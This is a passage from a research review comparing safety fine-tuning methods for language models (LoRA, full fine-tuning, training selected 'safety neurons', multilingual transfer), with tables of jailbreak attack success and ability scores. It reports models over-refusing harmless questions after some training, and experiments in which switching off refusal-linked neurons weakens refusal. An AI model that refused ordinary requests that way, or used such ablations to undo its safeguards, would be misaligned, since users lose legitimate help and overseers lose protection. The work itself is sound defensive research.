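Other research connects near-orthogonal directions with forgetting. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025) that the two methods leave very different structures in a model's weights. One difference, described in *The Intruder Threshold* (2026), is that LoRA can create "intruder dimensions", strong new directions nearly orthogonal to all the original ones, while full fine-tuning creates none. Weakening these directions restores the model's earlier behavior, so they seem to cause forgetting. The two accounts may be compatible. An intruder appears only when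 the update is strong enough, so a weak orthogonal update might do no harm while a strong one does.

Enforcing orthogonality had small or inconsistent effects in two studies. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that a penalty during training made little difference, and that removing the overlapping part afterwards helped on some tests but not on others. In a similar comparison on a series of image tasks, *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports 13.5% forgetting with ordinary LoRA and 12.9% with a version that enforces orthogonality, a difference that could easily be chance. Ordinary LoRA may already be orthogonal enough, or orthogonality may not be what protects the model.

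### Choosing the directions in advance

Ordinary LoRA starts with arbitrary directions and learns useful ones during training. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents SAILS, a method that selects directions before training starts, choosing ones that seem related to safety. SAILS uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Each feature has its own direction in the hidden state, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as moral judgment or data privacy.

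The researchers run safe and unsafe answers through the model and select the features whose average activation differs most between the two. They condense the directions of these features into 16 and initialize $B$ with these instead of the usual zeros. Training then proceeds as in ordinary LoRA.

Training started from base models and used 11,532 safety conversations and 2,883 general examples. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on a test from the same source as the training data, along with Llama's score on five general tests. DoRA is a variant of LoRA. The released assistants are the developers' own fully post-trained versions.

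| Method | Gemma-2-9B, safe answers | Llama-3.1-8B, safe answers | Llama, general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.6 | 62.0 | – |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 94.2 | 90.6 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.2 | 92.8 | 0.339 |
| LoRA | 92.4 | 92.0 | 0.652 |
| DoRA | 86.0 | 89.6 | 0.670 |
| SAILS | 99.6 | 99.2 | 0.670 |
| Released assistant | 98.2 | 97.8 | – |

SAILS has the highest safety rate on both models and trains only 0.19% of Gemma's weights. But a prompt with safety instructions brings Gemma's safety rate to 94.2% without training. On HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful requests, SAILS is about as safe as Gemma's released assistant.

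Some answers that look safe are useless. When asked how to smuggle drugs, a SAILS model replied "Who is your favorite superhero?" and then apologized for not understanding. The judge gives its best mark to a refusal and its worst to full compliance, so a confused answer can score well. The safety rates also don't measure how often the models refuse harmless questions.

Wang and colleagues motivate SAILS by saying that LoRA consistently makes models less safe than full fine-tuning. They cite Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who found the two about equally safe. Wang and colleagues' own results don't support the claim either. LoRA and full fine-tuning are within two points on all three models they tested, and on Llama, LoRA keeps far more general ability.

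SAILS's advantage over LoRA may also depend on tuning. All the adapters used the same learning rate, and *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that many LoRA variants, including several with special starting values, perform about equally once researchers tune the rate for each. SAILS may also learn faster only because $B$ doesn't start at zero. A run that filled $B$ with random directions of the same size would show whether the safety features matter. The features do seem to affect behavior, since amplifying them in an untrained model reduced the toxicity of its answers by up to a third, and suppressing them increased it.

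The studies also differ on the rank needed. SAILS produced 86.2% safe answers at rank 1 and 96.8% at rank 16 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman needed only rank 1. Their data may explain this, because one direction could be enough to produce the same short thought every time. Their models may also have had less to learn than base models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ten examples were enough to bring out refusals in reasoning models, which suggests that these models already had the ability to refuse.

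### Were the full fine-tuning runs well tuned?

A comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate. Too high a rate makes full fine-tuning damage the model more than necessary. The same rate also has different effects under the two methods. Thinking Machines Lab tried a range of rates for each and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. When *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) compared models trained to answer in German, full fine-tuning at a rate of $10^{-5}$ behaved like LoRA at about $8 \times 10^{-5}$.

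*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports a larger search across nine models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and four business data sets. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The table compares the safety studies with these results.

| Study | Full fine-tuning rate | LoRA rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
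| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | $10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 5 |
| Mou and colleagues | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 10 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, best rates | about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-3}$ | about 33 |

The ratios are rough because the effect of a LoRA learning rate also depends on $\alpha$, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman probably updated their full models much more strongly than their adapters. Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer* lists keeping the full fine-tuning rate when switching to LoRA as a common mistake. Here that mistake would have favored LoRA, since a gentler update tends to preserve more of the original model and these adapters still learned to refuse. Testing a copy of the model after every pass through the data helps a little, because it includes full models with less training, but it can't replace a run at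 a lower rate.

Mou and colleagues' baseline is harder to dismiss. They chose a low learning rate for full fine-tuning after seeing that higher ones caused severe forgetting, and Llama's MMLU score still collapsed. Their LoRA rate was also low, about a hundredth of the best rate O'Neill and colleagues found, which might be another reason for the weak DPO results. For Qwen and Mistral, the two methods did not produce equally safe models. Full fine-tuning took Qwen to 0.05%, well below LoRA's 7.80%, and a shorter full run might have reached 7.80% with less damage. The objection is weaker for Llama, where both methods ended below half a percent.

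Research outside safety shows that the choice of learning rate can change how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2, a small older model, at many learning rates and saved copies during training. For every LoRA copy, they found a fully fine-tuned copy that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They got the same overall result when they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics. When they compared the two methods only at the learning rate where each learned best, LoRA appeared to forget less, as earlier research had reported. But full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate. This worked best with the optimizer that the developer had used to pretrain the model.

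Two smaller experiments suggest that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning largely because it learns less. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught new facts to a model with 1.5 billion weights until both methods had learned about the same amount. LoRA then forgot about as much as full fine-tuning, for example 50.4% compared with 46.5% on a medical test. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small text classifier, on several tasks in turn. It forgot 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. The LoRA model's final accuracy was also lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so it forgot less partly because it had learned less.

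LoRA may suit safety training better than these tasks, because refusal seems easier to learn than mathematics or medicine. If a rank-1 adapter can learn refusal fully, LoRA's tendency to learn less than full fine-tuning is not much of a disadvantage. The gap is usually small on other tasks too. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

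Poor tuning can also put LoRA at a disadvantage. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifiers that label prompts as safe or unsafe, and full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points at learning rates chosen in advance. For one of the classifiers, a better learning rate would have improved LoRA's result by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. Developers who do choose an adapter have little reason to avoid ordinary LoRA. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six parameter-efficient methods, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of twelve settings.

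Better data can also improve the full fine-tuning baseline. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* attributes the loss of reasoning ability to safety answers that don't resemble the model's own writing. Rewriting the DirectRefusal dataset to fit the target model improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so some of the loss that researchers blame on full fine-tuning may come from DirectRefusal.

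### Which models benefit

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found no useful advantage for LoRA on an instruction-tuned model, while Mou and colleagues found a large one on four. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | One, with 1.5 billion weights | Four, with 7 to 14 billion weights |
| Safety data | One short thought, then a refusal | Jailbreaks with varied safe answers |
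| Tests of ability | Three short language-understanding tests | Conversation, knowledge, mathematics and code |
| LoRA rate divided by full rate | 1 | 10 |

The theory of high-dimensional skills can explain part of the disagreement. Mathematics and code may be high-dimensional even in an ordinary assistant, so LoRA would protect them there too. The theory explains the conversation scores less well. On MT-Bench, which tests how well a model handles requests over two turns, Llama scored 7.43 out of 10 before training, 7.31 after LoRA and 6.06 after full fine-tuning. If following instructions were too simple a skill for LoRA to protect, the LoRA score should have been lower. Instruction tuning alone therefore does not remove LoRA's advantage. The Qwen model's small size seems at least as likely a reason for the failure, but nobody has tested it separately.

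An experiment could separate these explanations by building an instruction-tuned and a reasoning version of the same base model at each of two sizes, 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Researchers would train all four models on both safety sets, using LoRA and full fine-tuning at five learning rates each, which makes 80 runs in all. They would save checkpoints during training and compare only those with the same attack success rate. The tests would have to include mathematics, instruction following and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

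If the theory is right, LoRA's advantage should be larger for mathematics than for simple instructions at both model sizes. If size is the reason, the advantage should disappear in both small models, including the reasoning model. If it disappears everywhere once full fine-tuning uses a suitable learning rate, the earlier results mostly reflect how strongly each model was trained. LoRA would still need less memory, but developers with enough GPUs would have no safety reason to prefer it.

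## Training only the neurons tied to refusal

LoRA restricts a safety update to a few directions, but the update can still affect every neuron in the matrices it adapts. Some researchers instead identify the neurons that a model relies on when it refuses, and train only those. If the same few neurons control refusal in every language and for every type of input, English training data might be enough, and freezing the other weights should protect the model's general abilities. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, tested this idea on text models, and Shi and colleagues (2026) tested it on vision-language models. The two groups disagree about whether English data is enough.

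### How researchers find the neurons

To find the neurons tied to refusal, researchers run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model and score how much each neuron matters for each set. In every layer, they keep the neurons with the highest scores on harmful requests and remove any that also score highly on harmless ones, because a neuron that is always active probably handles something general, such as grammar. They then set the remaining neurons' outputs to zero and check whether the model complies with harmful requests more often. They repeat the search in other languages or with images, and look for neurons that turn up in more than one search. Finally, they train the chosen neurons on safety data and freeze all other weights.

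The table shows invented scores for a model with only ten neurons.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| English, harmless | 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Swahili, harmful | 8 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Swahili, harmless | 9 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

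Suppose the researchers keep the top four neurons in each row. For harmful English requests, these are 1, 3, 4 and 7. Neurons 1 and 3 are also in the top four for harmless English requests, so removing them leaves 4 and 7 as the English safety neurons. The same step in Swahili leaves 4 and 9, so neuron 4 is the only safety neuron the two languages share. One weakness of this method is that a neuron can count as a safety neuron even when its two scores are close. Neuron 7 scores 6 for harmful English requests and 4 for harmless ones, but it qualifies because the 4 falls just below the cutoff for harmless requests.

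Zhang and colleagues would train neurons 4 and 7 on both English and Swahili examples, hoping that neuron 7 would begin to respond to harmful Swahili requests too. Shi and colleagues would train only neuron 4, using only English examples. Both groups use the abbreviation "MS-Neurons", but Zhang and colleagues use it for the safety neurons of a single language, and Shi and colleagues for safety neurons shared by images and text.

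The groups also search different parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues search the attention part of each layer, which moves information between tokens. They score neuron $n$ by how much the model's output changes when the neuron is off:

$$I(n) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f(x) - f_{-n}(x)\rVert$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of numbers the model outputs for the text $x$, $f_{-n}(x)$ is the output without neuron $n$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all texts in the set. For each language, the harmful set has 802 jailbreak prompts with refusals, and the harmless set has 1,000 ordinary tasks with normal answers. The group keeps the top 3% of neurons in each layer before subtracting.

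Shi and colleagues search the feed-forward part and use a score that takes only one pass through the model per example:

$$s_j = \frac{\bar a_j\,\lVert d_j\rVert}{\sum_k \bar a_k\,\lVert d_k\rVert}$$

Here $\bar a_j$ is the average strength of neuron $j$'s activation, and $d_j$ is the vector the neuron adds to the hidden state when it is active. A neuron that is often active but adds little gets a low score. The group runs the search separately for requests whose harm is mainly in the image and those whose harm is mainly in the text, keeping the top 10% of neurons in each layer. A neuron qualifies only if it appears in both sets in English and in both sets in at least one other language.

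Zhang and colleagues chose attention to study how information moves through the model, while Shi and colleagues cite research suggesting that feed-forward layers store knowledge. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that a feed-forward neuron works on one token position at a time and can't compare words, so it can't find the harmful word in a request by itself. It can only strengthen or transform a signal already in the hidden state. The two groups may therefore be training different stages of the same process. Neither group compared attention and feed-forward neurons in the same model.

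Other definitions of safety neurons could select still other neurons. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes an earlier method that compares a safety-trained model's activations on harmful requests with those of its base model. *NeST* (2026) trains a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and keeps the neurons that contribute unusually strongly to a "harmful" classification. Liang and colleagues require a large difference in average activation and little overlap between the two sets, which would probably exclude borderline neurons like neuron 7.

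All these comparisons depend on how similar the two sets of requests are. Jailbreak prompts differ from ordinary tasks in style and subject as well as in harm, so some of the selected neurons may respond to style or subject. In an earlier study from April, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons using a prompt that told the model the input was harmful and that it must refuse. If they added this prompt only to the harmful inputs, as its wording suggests, some of the neurons may respond to the instruction instead of the harm. Matched pairs such as those in MSafeTemp, which keep the wording and change only what the user wants, would be better for the search.

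### Switching the neurons off

In both main studies, switching off safety neurons weakened refusal much more than switching off the same number of random neurons. The table shows attack success in percent. Zhang and colleagues switched off each language's own safety neurons, and Shi and colleagues switched off the shared ones.

| Study and test | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off |
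|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31.5 | 34.3 | 67.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 19.9 | 22.5 | 52.4 |
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B, harm in the image | 30.7 | 28.3 | 50.4 |
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B, harm in the text | 19.6 | 20.3 | 51.0 |

General ability hardly changed in the vision-language model. Its score fell from 50.9 to 50.7 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, and from 67.7 to 66.7 on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. These neurons therefore matter for refusal but seem to matter little for mathematics or understanding images.

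Evidence is mixed on whether safety depends mostly on neurons shared between languages. Zhang and colleagues describe other languages as relying strictly on neurons shared with English. But when they switched off only the shared neurons in Llama, attack success on MultiJail in the other languages rose by 6 points, from 35.1% to 40.7%. Switching off all of each language's safety neurons had raised it by 36 points, averaged over all languages including English. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from neurons that the languages don't share with English. In Shi and colleagues' tests, switching off neurons shared between languages had the larger effect, raising attack success by 20 points for harmful images and 31 for harmful text, compared with 4 and 7 for the language-specific ones. Their shared set combines the overlaps of five languages with English, so it may have had more effect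 simply because it contains more neurons.

Both groups also report that languages with more of these neurons are safer. In the April study, Shi and colleagues found correlations of −0.81 and −0.70 between the number of safety neurons and attack success across ten languages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other languages are less safe than English because they have too few safety neurons, but their own overlap figures imply that Bengali has more than English. In English, 94.7% of the neurons that matter most for harmless requests also matter most for harmful ones, compared with 91.0% in Bengali. Since Zhang and colleagues keep the same number of neurons for both kinds of request, Bengali should have about 1.7 times as many safety neurons.

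### Training on translated examples

Zhang and colleagues translated the 802 harmful English requests and their refusals into the other languages, then trained only the English safety neurons for three passes over the combined set. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests, and then on MultiJail. The averages cover English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali, Afrikaans, Nepali and Thai.

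| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.77 / 10.93 | 15.60 / 19.86 | 30.22 / 31.47 |
| All weights | 1.02 / 8.84 | 1.15 / 9.25 | 0.27 / 3.76 |
| English safety neurons | 0.33 / 1.59 | 1.13 / 8.75 | 0.22 / 2.22 |
| Random neurons | 1.48 / 5.12 | 9.59 / 19.46 | 5.19 / 13.06 |
| English safety neurons, English data only | 42.88 / 23.49 | 12.20 / 21.72 | 7.22 / 10.98 |

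Training about 0.5% of the weights made all three models at least as safe as full fine-tuning did, though the difference is tiny for Qwen. Neuron training also preserved more general ability. Full fine-tuning lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 79.0 to 12.9, while neuron training left it at 79.4. As in the LoRA experiments by Mou and colleagues, refusals and wrongly formatted answers probably explain much of the drop after full fine-tuning. Qwen lost 5 points with full fine-tuning and 1 with neuron training.

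Training on English data alone made Llama much safer, barely changed Qwen and made Gemma far less safe, raising attack success on AdvBench-x from 7.77% to 42.88%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method needs translated data. It may not need data in every language, however. When they left Bengali out of Llama's training set, attack success in Bengali still fell from 65.7% and 72.9% on the two tests to 12.8% and 15.2%. With Bengali included, it fell to 0.6% and 6.0%.

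Some of the published numbers are doubtful. The paper reports the same LoRA scores for Gemma and Llama, 33.06% on MultiJail and 2.66% on AdvBench-x, although the untrained models differ widely. At least one model's scores are probably a copying error, so the paper's claim that LoRA can make a model less safe on MultiJail is unreliable. Another baseline, in which the model checks its own answers, also has identical AdvBench-x results for both models. The starting rates for Bengali on the two tests are swapped between two tables. None of these errors directly affects the neuron results, but they make small differences hard to trust.

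The share of weights that Zhang and colleagues report training is also puzzling. Llama's attention matrices hold about a sixth of its weights, so the top 3% of their neurons make up 0.5% of the model, which is almost exactly the reported share. But subtracting the neurons that also matter for harmless requests should have removed about 95% of this top 3%, leaving less than 0.03% of the model. Either the group trained many neurons that are not specific to safety, or it counted the weights in some other way.

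Zhang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, a common problem after safety training. They give a few examples, including one in which the trained Qwen model provides a recipe when asked for a "Chocolate Bomb" dessert, but these are too few to rule the problem out.

### Training on English examples alone

Shi and colleagues took their harmful examples from Lingua-SafetyBench, a set of 100,440 image-text pairs. Its developers translated English examples and had people verify the translations (*Lingua-SafetyBench*, 2026). Each question makes little sense without its image. Labels show whether the harm is mainly in the image or the text, which lets Shi and colleagues search for the two kinds of safety neuron separately.

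The researchers looked for shared neurons in Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish, then trained those neurons only on English examples. For testing, they added Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian, which they had used in the search for safety neurons only for the harmless examples. The table shows average attack success over all ten languages, first for harm in the image and then for harm in the text.

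| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.08 / 29.30 | 23.61 / 16.21 | 30.71 / 19.57 |
| All weights | 8.06 / 6.91 | 13.49 / 7.11 | 17.66 / 9.26 |
| LoRA | 11.39 / 10.66 | 11.59 / 6.09 | 14.84 / 8.13 |
| Random neurons | 17.74 / 14.53 | 12.42 / 8.98 | 19.29 / 12.42 |
| Shared safety neurons | 4.92 / 5.63 | 5.71 / 2.89 | 10.04 / 6.91 |

Training the shared neurons gave the lowest attack success in every column. For Qwen, attack success also fell in the four languages not used in the search, from 35.2% to 13.0% for images and from 21.3% to 8.5% for text. A guard model labeled the answers, and any answer it didn't label as safe counted as a successful attack. Its labels agreed with human ratings on about 93% of a sample of 1,280 answers.

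Neuron training protected general ability in Gemma, whose MGSM score went from 56.8 to 56.0, compared with 46.3 after full fine-tuning and 47.9 after LoRA. All three kinds of training raised Qwen's score. Neuron training didn't prevent over-refusal. Gemma refused 20 of 218 harmless questions about images, up from 4 before training and close to the counts after full fine-tuning (19) and LoRA (16). Qwen refused 14, one fewer than before.

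Shi and colleagues describe the settings as matched but list learning rates only for their own method, with a different rate for each model, so it is hard to tell how well they tuned the full fine-tuning runs. As with LoRA, a poorly chosen learning rate for full fine-tuning could make training only the neurons look better by comparison than it should.

### How much random neurons achieve

Training random neurons also made the models much safer. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, it achieved 49–63% of the reduction in attack success that training the shared neurons did. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the share was 62–85% for Gemma and Llama, so their description of the gains as marginal is hard to accept. That description does fit Qwen on MultiJail, where the share was only 4%.

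The LoRA studies suggest why training randomly chosen neurons can also teach refusal. If a rank-1 adapter in a third of a model's layers is enough, a small random set of neurons spread across all layers probably is too. Training the selected neurons still works better, so the search is useful, but a model can learn to refuse without them.

The training data can matter more than the choice of neurons. In April, Shi and colleagues trained the same Qwen vision-language model on 9,830 Lingua-SafetyBench examples from all ten languages, ten times as many as were used for English alone in July. The table compares the two studies, again listing harm in the image first.

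| Training on Qwen3-VL-8B | English only (July) | Ten languages (April) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.71 / 19.57 | 30.71 / 19.57 |
| LoRA | 14.84 / 8.13 | 7.22 / 6.88 |
| Random neurons | 19.29 / 12.42 | 7.66 / 7.34 |
| Selected neurons | 10.04 / 6.91 | 6.19 / 5.47 |

With data in all ten languages, training random neurons achieved 94% of the improvement for harmful images and 87% for harmful text. It also worked better on images than training the selected neurons with English data alone. Choosing the right neurons therefore seems to matter most when the training data is limited to one language. The comparison isn't exact, because the April runs made five passes through the data instead of three and used a stricter cutoff to select neurons. The additional examples might also have helped even if they had all been in English.

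The April study also found that, within a language, 70–80% of the safety neurons for images and text were the same. French, German and Spanish shared about 55–60% of their safety neurons with one another, while Chinese shared only 30–40% with European languages. Training on French and Spanish examples worked better when the group updated neurons selected in German than when it updated neurons selected in Chinese. A search for safety neurons in a few European languages may therefore miss ones that matter in unrelated languages.

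### Letting training choose the neurons

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) replace the scores with a trained selection. They give each feed-forward neuron an on-off switch, freeze the model's weights and train only the switches. They train the switches so that the model should write refusals when only the selected neurons are on, and comply with harmful requests when only the remaining neurons are on. A penalty keeps the selection small. They call the selected neurons a refusal circuit.

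The researchers searched for refusal circuits in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B before any safety training, and in an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the feed-forward neurons. With only these neurons and the attention layers active, the models refused every harmful request in one test, while the complete models refused 16–48%. However, the circuit may refuse everything, since the researchers trained the switches only on harmful requests and report no results for the circuit alone on harmless ones. Switching the circuit off is a more informative test. In Llama, this raised attack success from 48.4% to 91.2%, compared with 49.1% when a random set of the same size was switched off. In Qwen, though, switching off even a random set raised attack success from 32.7% to 64.2%.

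When the group repeated the search on the same model, the resulting circuits overlapped by only 26%, although each could produce refusals. A model apparently has many sets of neurons that can do this, which would also help explain why random neurons work so well.

In safety circuit alignment, Yu and colleagues restrict the safety update to one chosen circuit. They compared this with ordinary LoRA, training random neurons, and their own version of SN-Tune, an earlier method that selects safety neurons by their scores. The table shows the results for Llama after supervised fine-tuning. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous.

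| Training | Attack success, HarmBench | Refusal of harmless questions, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 0.8 |
| LoRA | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| Random neurons | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| SN-Tune | 0.0 | 86.4 |
| Refusal circuit | 5.7 | 1.6 |

SN-Tune shows that training a small set of safety neurons can produce a model that refuses nearly everything that sounds dangerous, so the lack of refusal tests in the study by Zhang and colleagues is a more serious gap. Training the refusal circuit avoided this problem, but on XSTest's harmful requests, which are worded like the harmless ones, it lowered attack success only from 64.5% to 62.0%, compared with 50.5% for LoRA. The circuit-trained model seems to have learned to refuse obviously harmful requests without getting much better at difficult cases.

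Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence that choosing neurons helps, because they repeated the comparison with random neurons over four training runs per model. Average attack success on HarmBench was lower with the circuit than with random neurons for Llama (5.5% compared with 20.3%), Qwen (11.3% compared with 19.8%) and Mistral (5.4% compared with 12.6%). Results often varied by several points between runs, so small differences in the single-run studies could be chance. The advantage also depends on the training method. With DPO, training either the circuit or random neurons reduced Qwen's attack success to zero, and the random-neuron version refused fewer harmless questions (8.0% compared with 17.6%).

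### Why the studies disagree about English data

Shi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of neurons. They argue that Zhang and colleagues still need safety data in each language because their method doesn't isolate the neurons shared across languages. This may explain part of the difference, since the English safety neurons include many that other languages don't use. In the toy example, English-only training could mostly change neuron 7, which does nothing in Swahili.

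But the control runs by Shi and colleagues are evidence against this being the main explanation. Training a LoRA adapter, random neurons or the whole model on English data also lowered the average attack success rate across ten languages. For Gemma, full fine-tuning on English data reduced the rate from about 30% to 8% for images and 7% for text. Protection can therefore spread from English to other languages without selecting particular neurons, although training the shared neurons made it spread further.

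The languages and tests probably explain more. Shi and colleagues studied ten languages, most of them European, that all have plenty of digital text. Zhang and colleagues tested Bengali and Nepali, where models are weaker and refusals learned in English are less likely to carry over. Shi and colleagues also took their training and main test examples from the same collection, so the English examples prepared the model for the kinds of images and questions in the test. Zhang and colleagues trained on one group of jailbreak prompts and tested on other collections.

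Shi and colleagues also tested two lower-resource languages, Bengali and Javanese, using MultiJail's text requests on Qwen. The untrained model gave an unsafe answer to only one of the 315 Bengali requests, so that test provides almost no evidence about transfer. In Javanese, English-only training of the shared neurons reduced the number of unsafe answers from 18 to 15, but LoRA increased it to 25 and full fine-tuning to 27. These numbers are small, but the increases fit Zhang and colleagues' warning that English data can make a model less safe in other languages.

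A failed training run may also partly explain why attack success on Gemma jumped to 42.88%. Zhang and colleagues report only one result per model, and Gemma also did very badly on general tests after full fine-tuning on translated data. Their Llama results are much closer to those of Shi and colleagues, with English data reducing attack success on MultiJail from 31.5% to 11.0%. Together, the studies suggest that English data often helps in other languages but is unreliable, especially in languages the model knows poorly.

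For a direct test, researchers could train either the shared neurons or all the English safety neurons of one text model, using English data in some runs and translated data in others. They would repeat each run several times and test the trained models in Bengali and Nepali as well as French and German. If Shi and colleagues are right, English data should work reliably with the shared neurons and erratically with the full English set. If the language matters more than the choice of neurons, both sets should do well in French and poorly in Nepali.

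### Whether the method saves data or computing

Both methods still need text in other languages, but at different stages. Zhang and colleagues train the English safety neurons, which they can find using only English text, but they then need harmful requests and refusals translated into the other languages. Shi and colleagues need other languages for their search, which used 983 harmful image-text examples in each of six languages. The 4,915 examples that were not in English came from a collection that people had already translated and checked. The search also used 10,000 harmless questions about images in ten languages. However, their method needs no refusals outside English, and no harmful examples at all in languages such as Finnish.

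Neither group measured training time or memory. Zhang and colleagues used two A100 GPUs for neuron training, two for LoRA and four for full fine-tuning. This suggests that neuron training needs less memory than full fine-tuning, but not that it needs less than LoRA. Shi and colleagues trained each model on a single A800 GPU but don't list the hardware for their full fine-tuning runs.

The update by Shi and colleagues is in fact a LoRA adapter with a mask:

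$$W' = W + (M \odot B)A$$

The mask $M$ sets the rows of $B$ to zero for all neurons outside the chosen set, but $A$ trains in full. The April study used rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each layer. With the same arrangement, the $A$ matrices for Qwen's 36 layers would contain $8 \times 4{,}096 \times 72$, or about 2.4 million, parameters. This is 0.027% of the model, so nearly all of the reported 0.03% would be in $A$, which is not restricted to the chosen neurons.

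The update also changes more than 0.03% of the model's weights. For each chosen neuron, the adapter trains eight numbers in $B$, but multiplying by $A$ changes all 4,096 weights in the neuron's row. If the group chose 1% of the neurons, about 0.4% of Qwen's weights would change. The number of trained values is therefore a poor measure of how targeted the update is, though this doesn't make the results worse.

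Training only these neurons saves little memory compared with ordinary LoRA. An unmasked adapter on the same matrices has about 9.4 million weights, or 0.11% as many as the model. Training them at 16 bytes each takes about 0.15 GB, while the frozen model takes more than 17 GB. The method of Yu and colleagues saves even less because, as they note, its number of trainable weights stays the same however few neurons the circuit contains.

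The search can also take more computation than the training. Shi and colleagues ran 15,898 examples through the model to score its neurons, while three passes over the 983 English training examples amount to only 2,949. If all the examples are equally long, the search and the adapter training together take about two and a half times as much computation as full fine-tuning on the same English data, by the usual operation counts. The search and training would still probably take only minutes on one GPU.

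Zhang and colleagues don't describe their search in enough detail to show how much computing it takes. By their definition, Llama's attention layers contain 327,680 neurons. Switching off each one separately for all 1,802 prompts would take about 590 million runs of the model for a single language, so they must have used a shortcut. Yu and colleagues show that a search doesn't need much data or computing. They trained their switches on 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and stopped after 50 updates. A developer can also reuse the selected neurons in later training runs on the same model, although a new version of the model would probably need a new search.

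## Editing weights without training

Once researchers know which neurons a model relies on to refuse, they can calculate new weights for those neurons directly instead of training them. Liang and colleagues do this with sparse weight editing, which needs no gradients or written answers, so it could reduce the computation and data needed for safety alignment. Other researchers combine the weights of several versions of a model. Combining them takes only arithmetic, but someone has to train the versions first.

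### Why amplifying English safety neurons isn't enough

In a simpler first experiment, Liang and colleagues multiplied the activations of a model's English safety neurons by a constant while the model processed requests in other languages. Harmful answers became less common in several languages, but the size of the effect varied a lot.

To find out why, Liang and colleagues measured how many safety neurons each pair of languages shares. High-resource languages shared relatively many, while low-resource languages shared fewer with English and with one another. Similarly, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Bridges Safety?* that two models were safer in languages that had more connections between safety neurons in common with English. Liang and colleagues concluded that amplification works only if a language already activates the right neurons. In other languages, they argued, the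 model's response to harm has to change direction as well as strength.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, give a reason to doubt this. They tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a single direction, calculated from ten high-resource languages, separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. Harmful requests scored lower along this direction in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse. A neuron that responds only weakly to harm in Bengali could therefore miss the selection cutoff, which would make the overlap with English look smaller than it is.

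Oppong and colleagues found almost none of the English signal in Amharic, which both studies cover. But they measured how far harmful requests move the hidden state, and a small but consistent movement can still separate two groups.

### How the edit works

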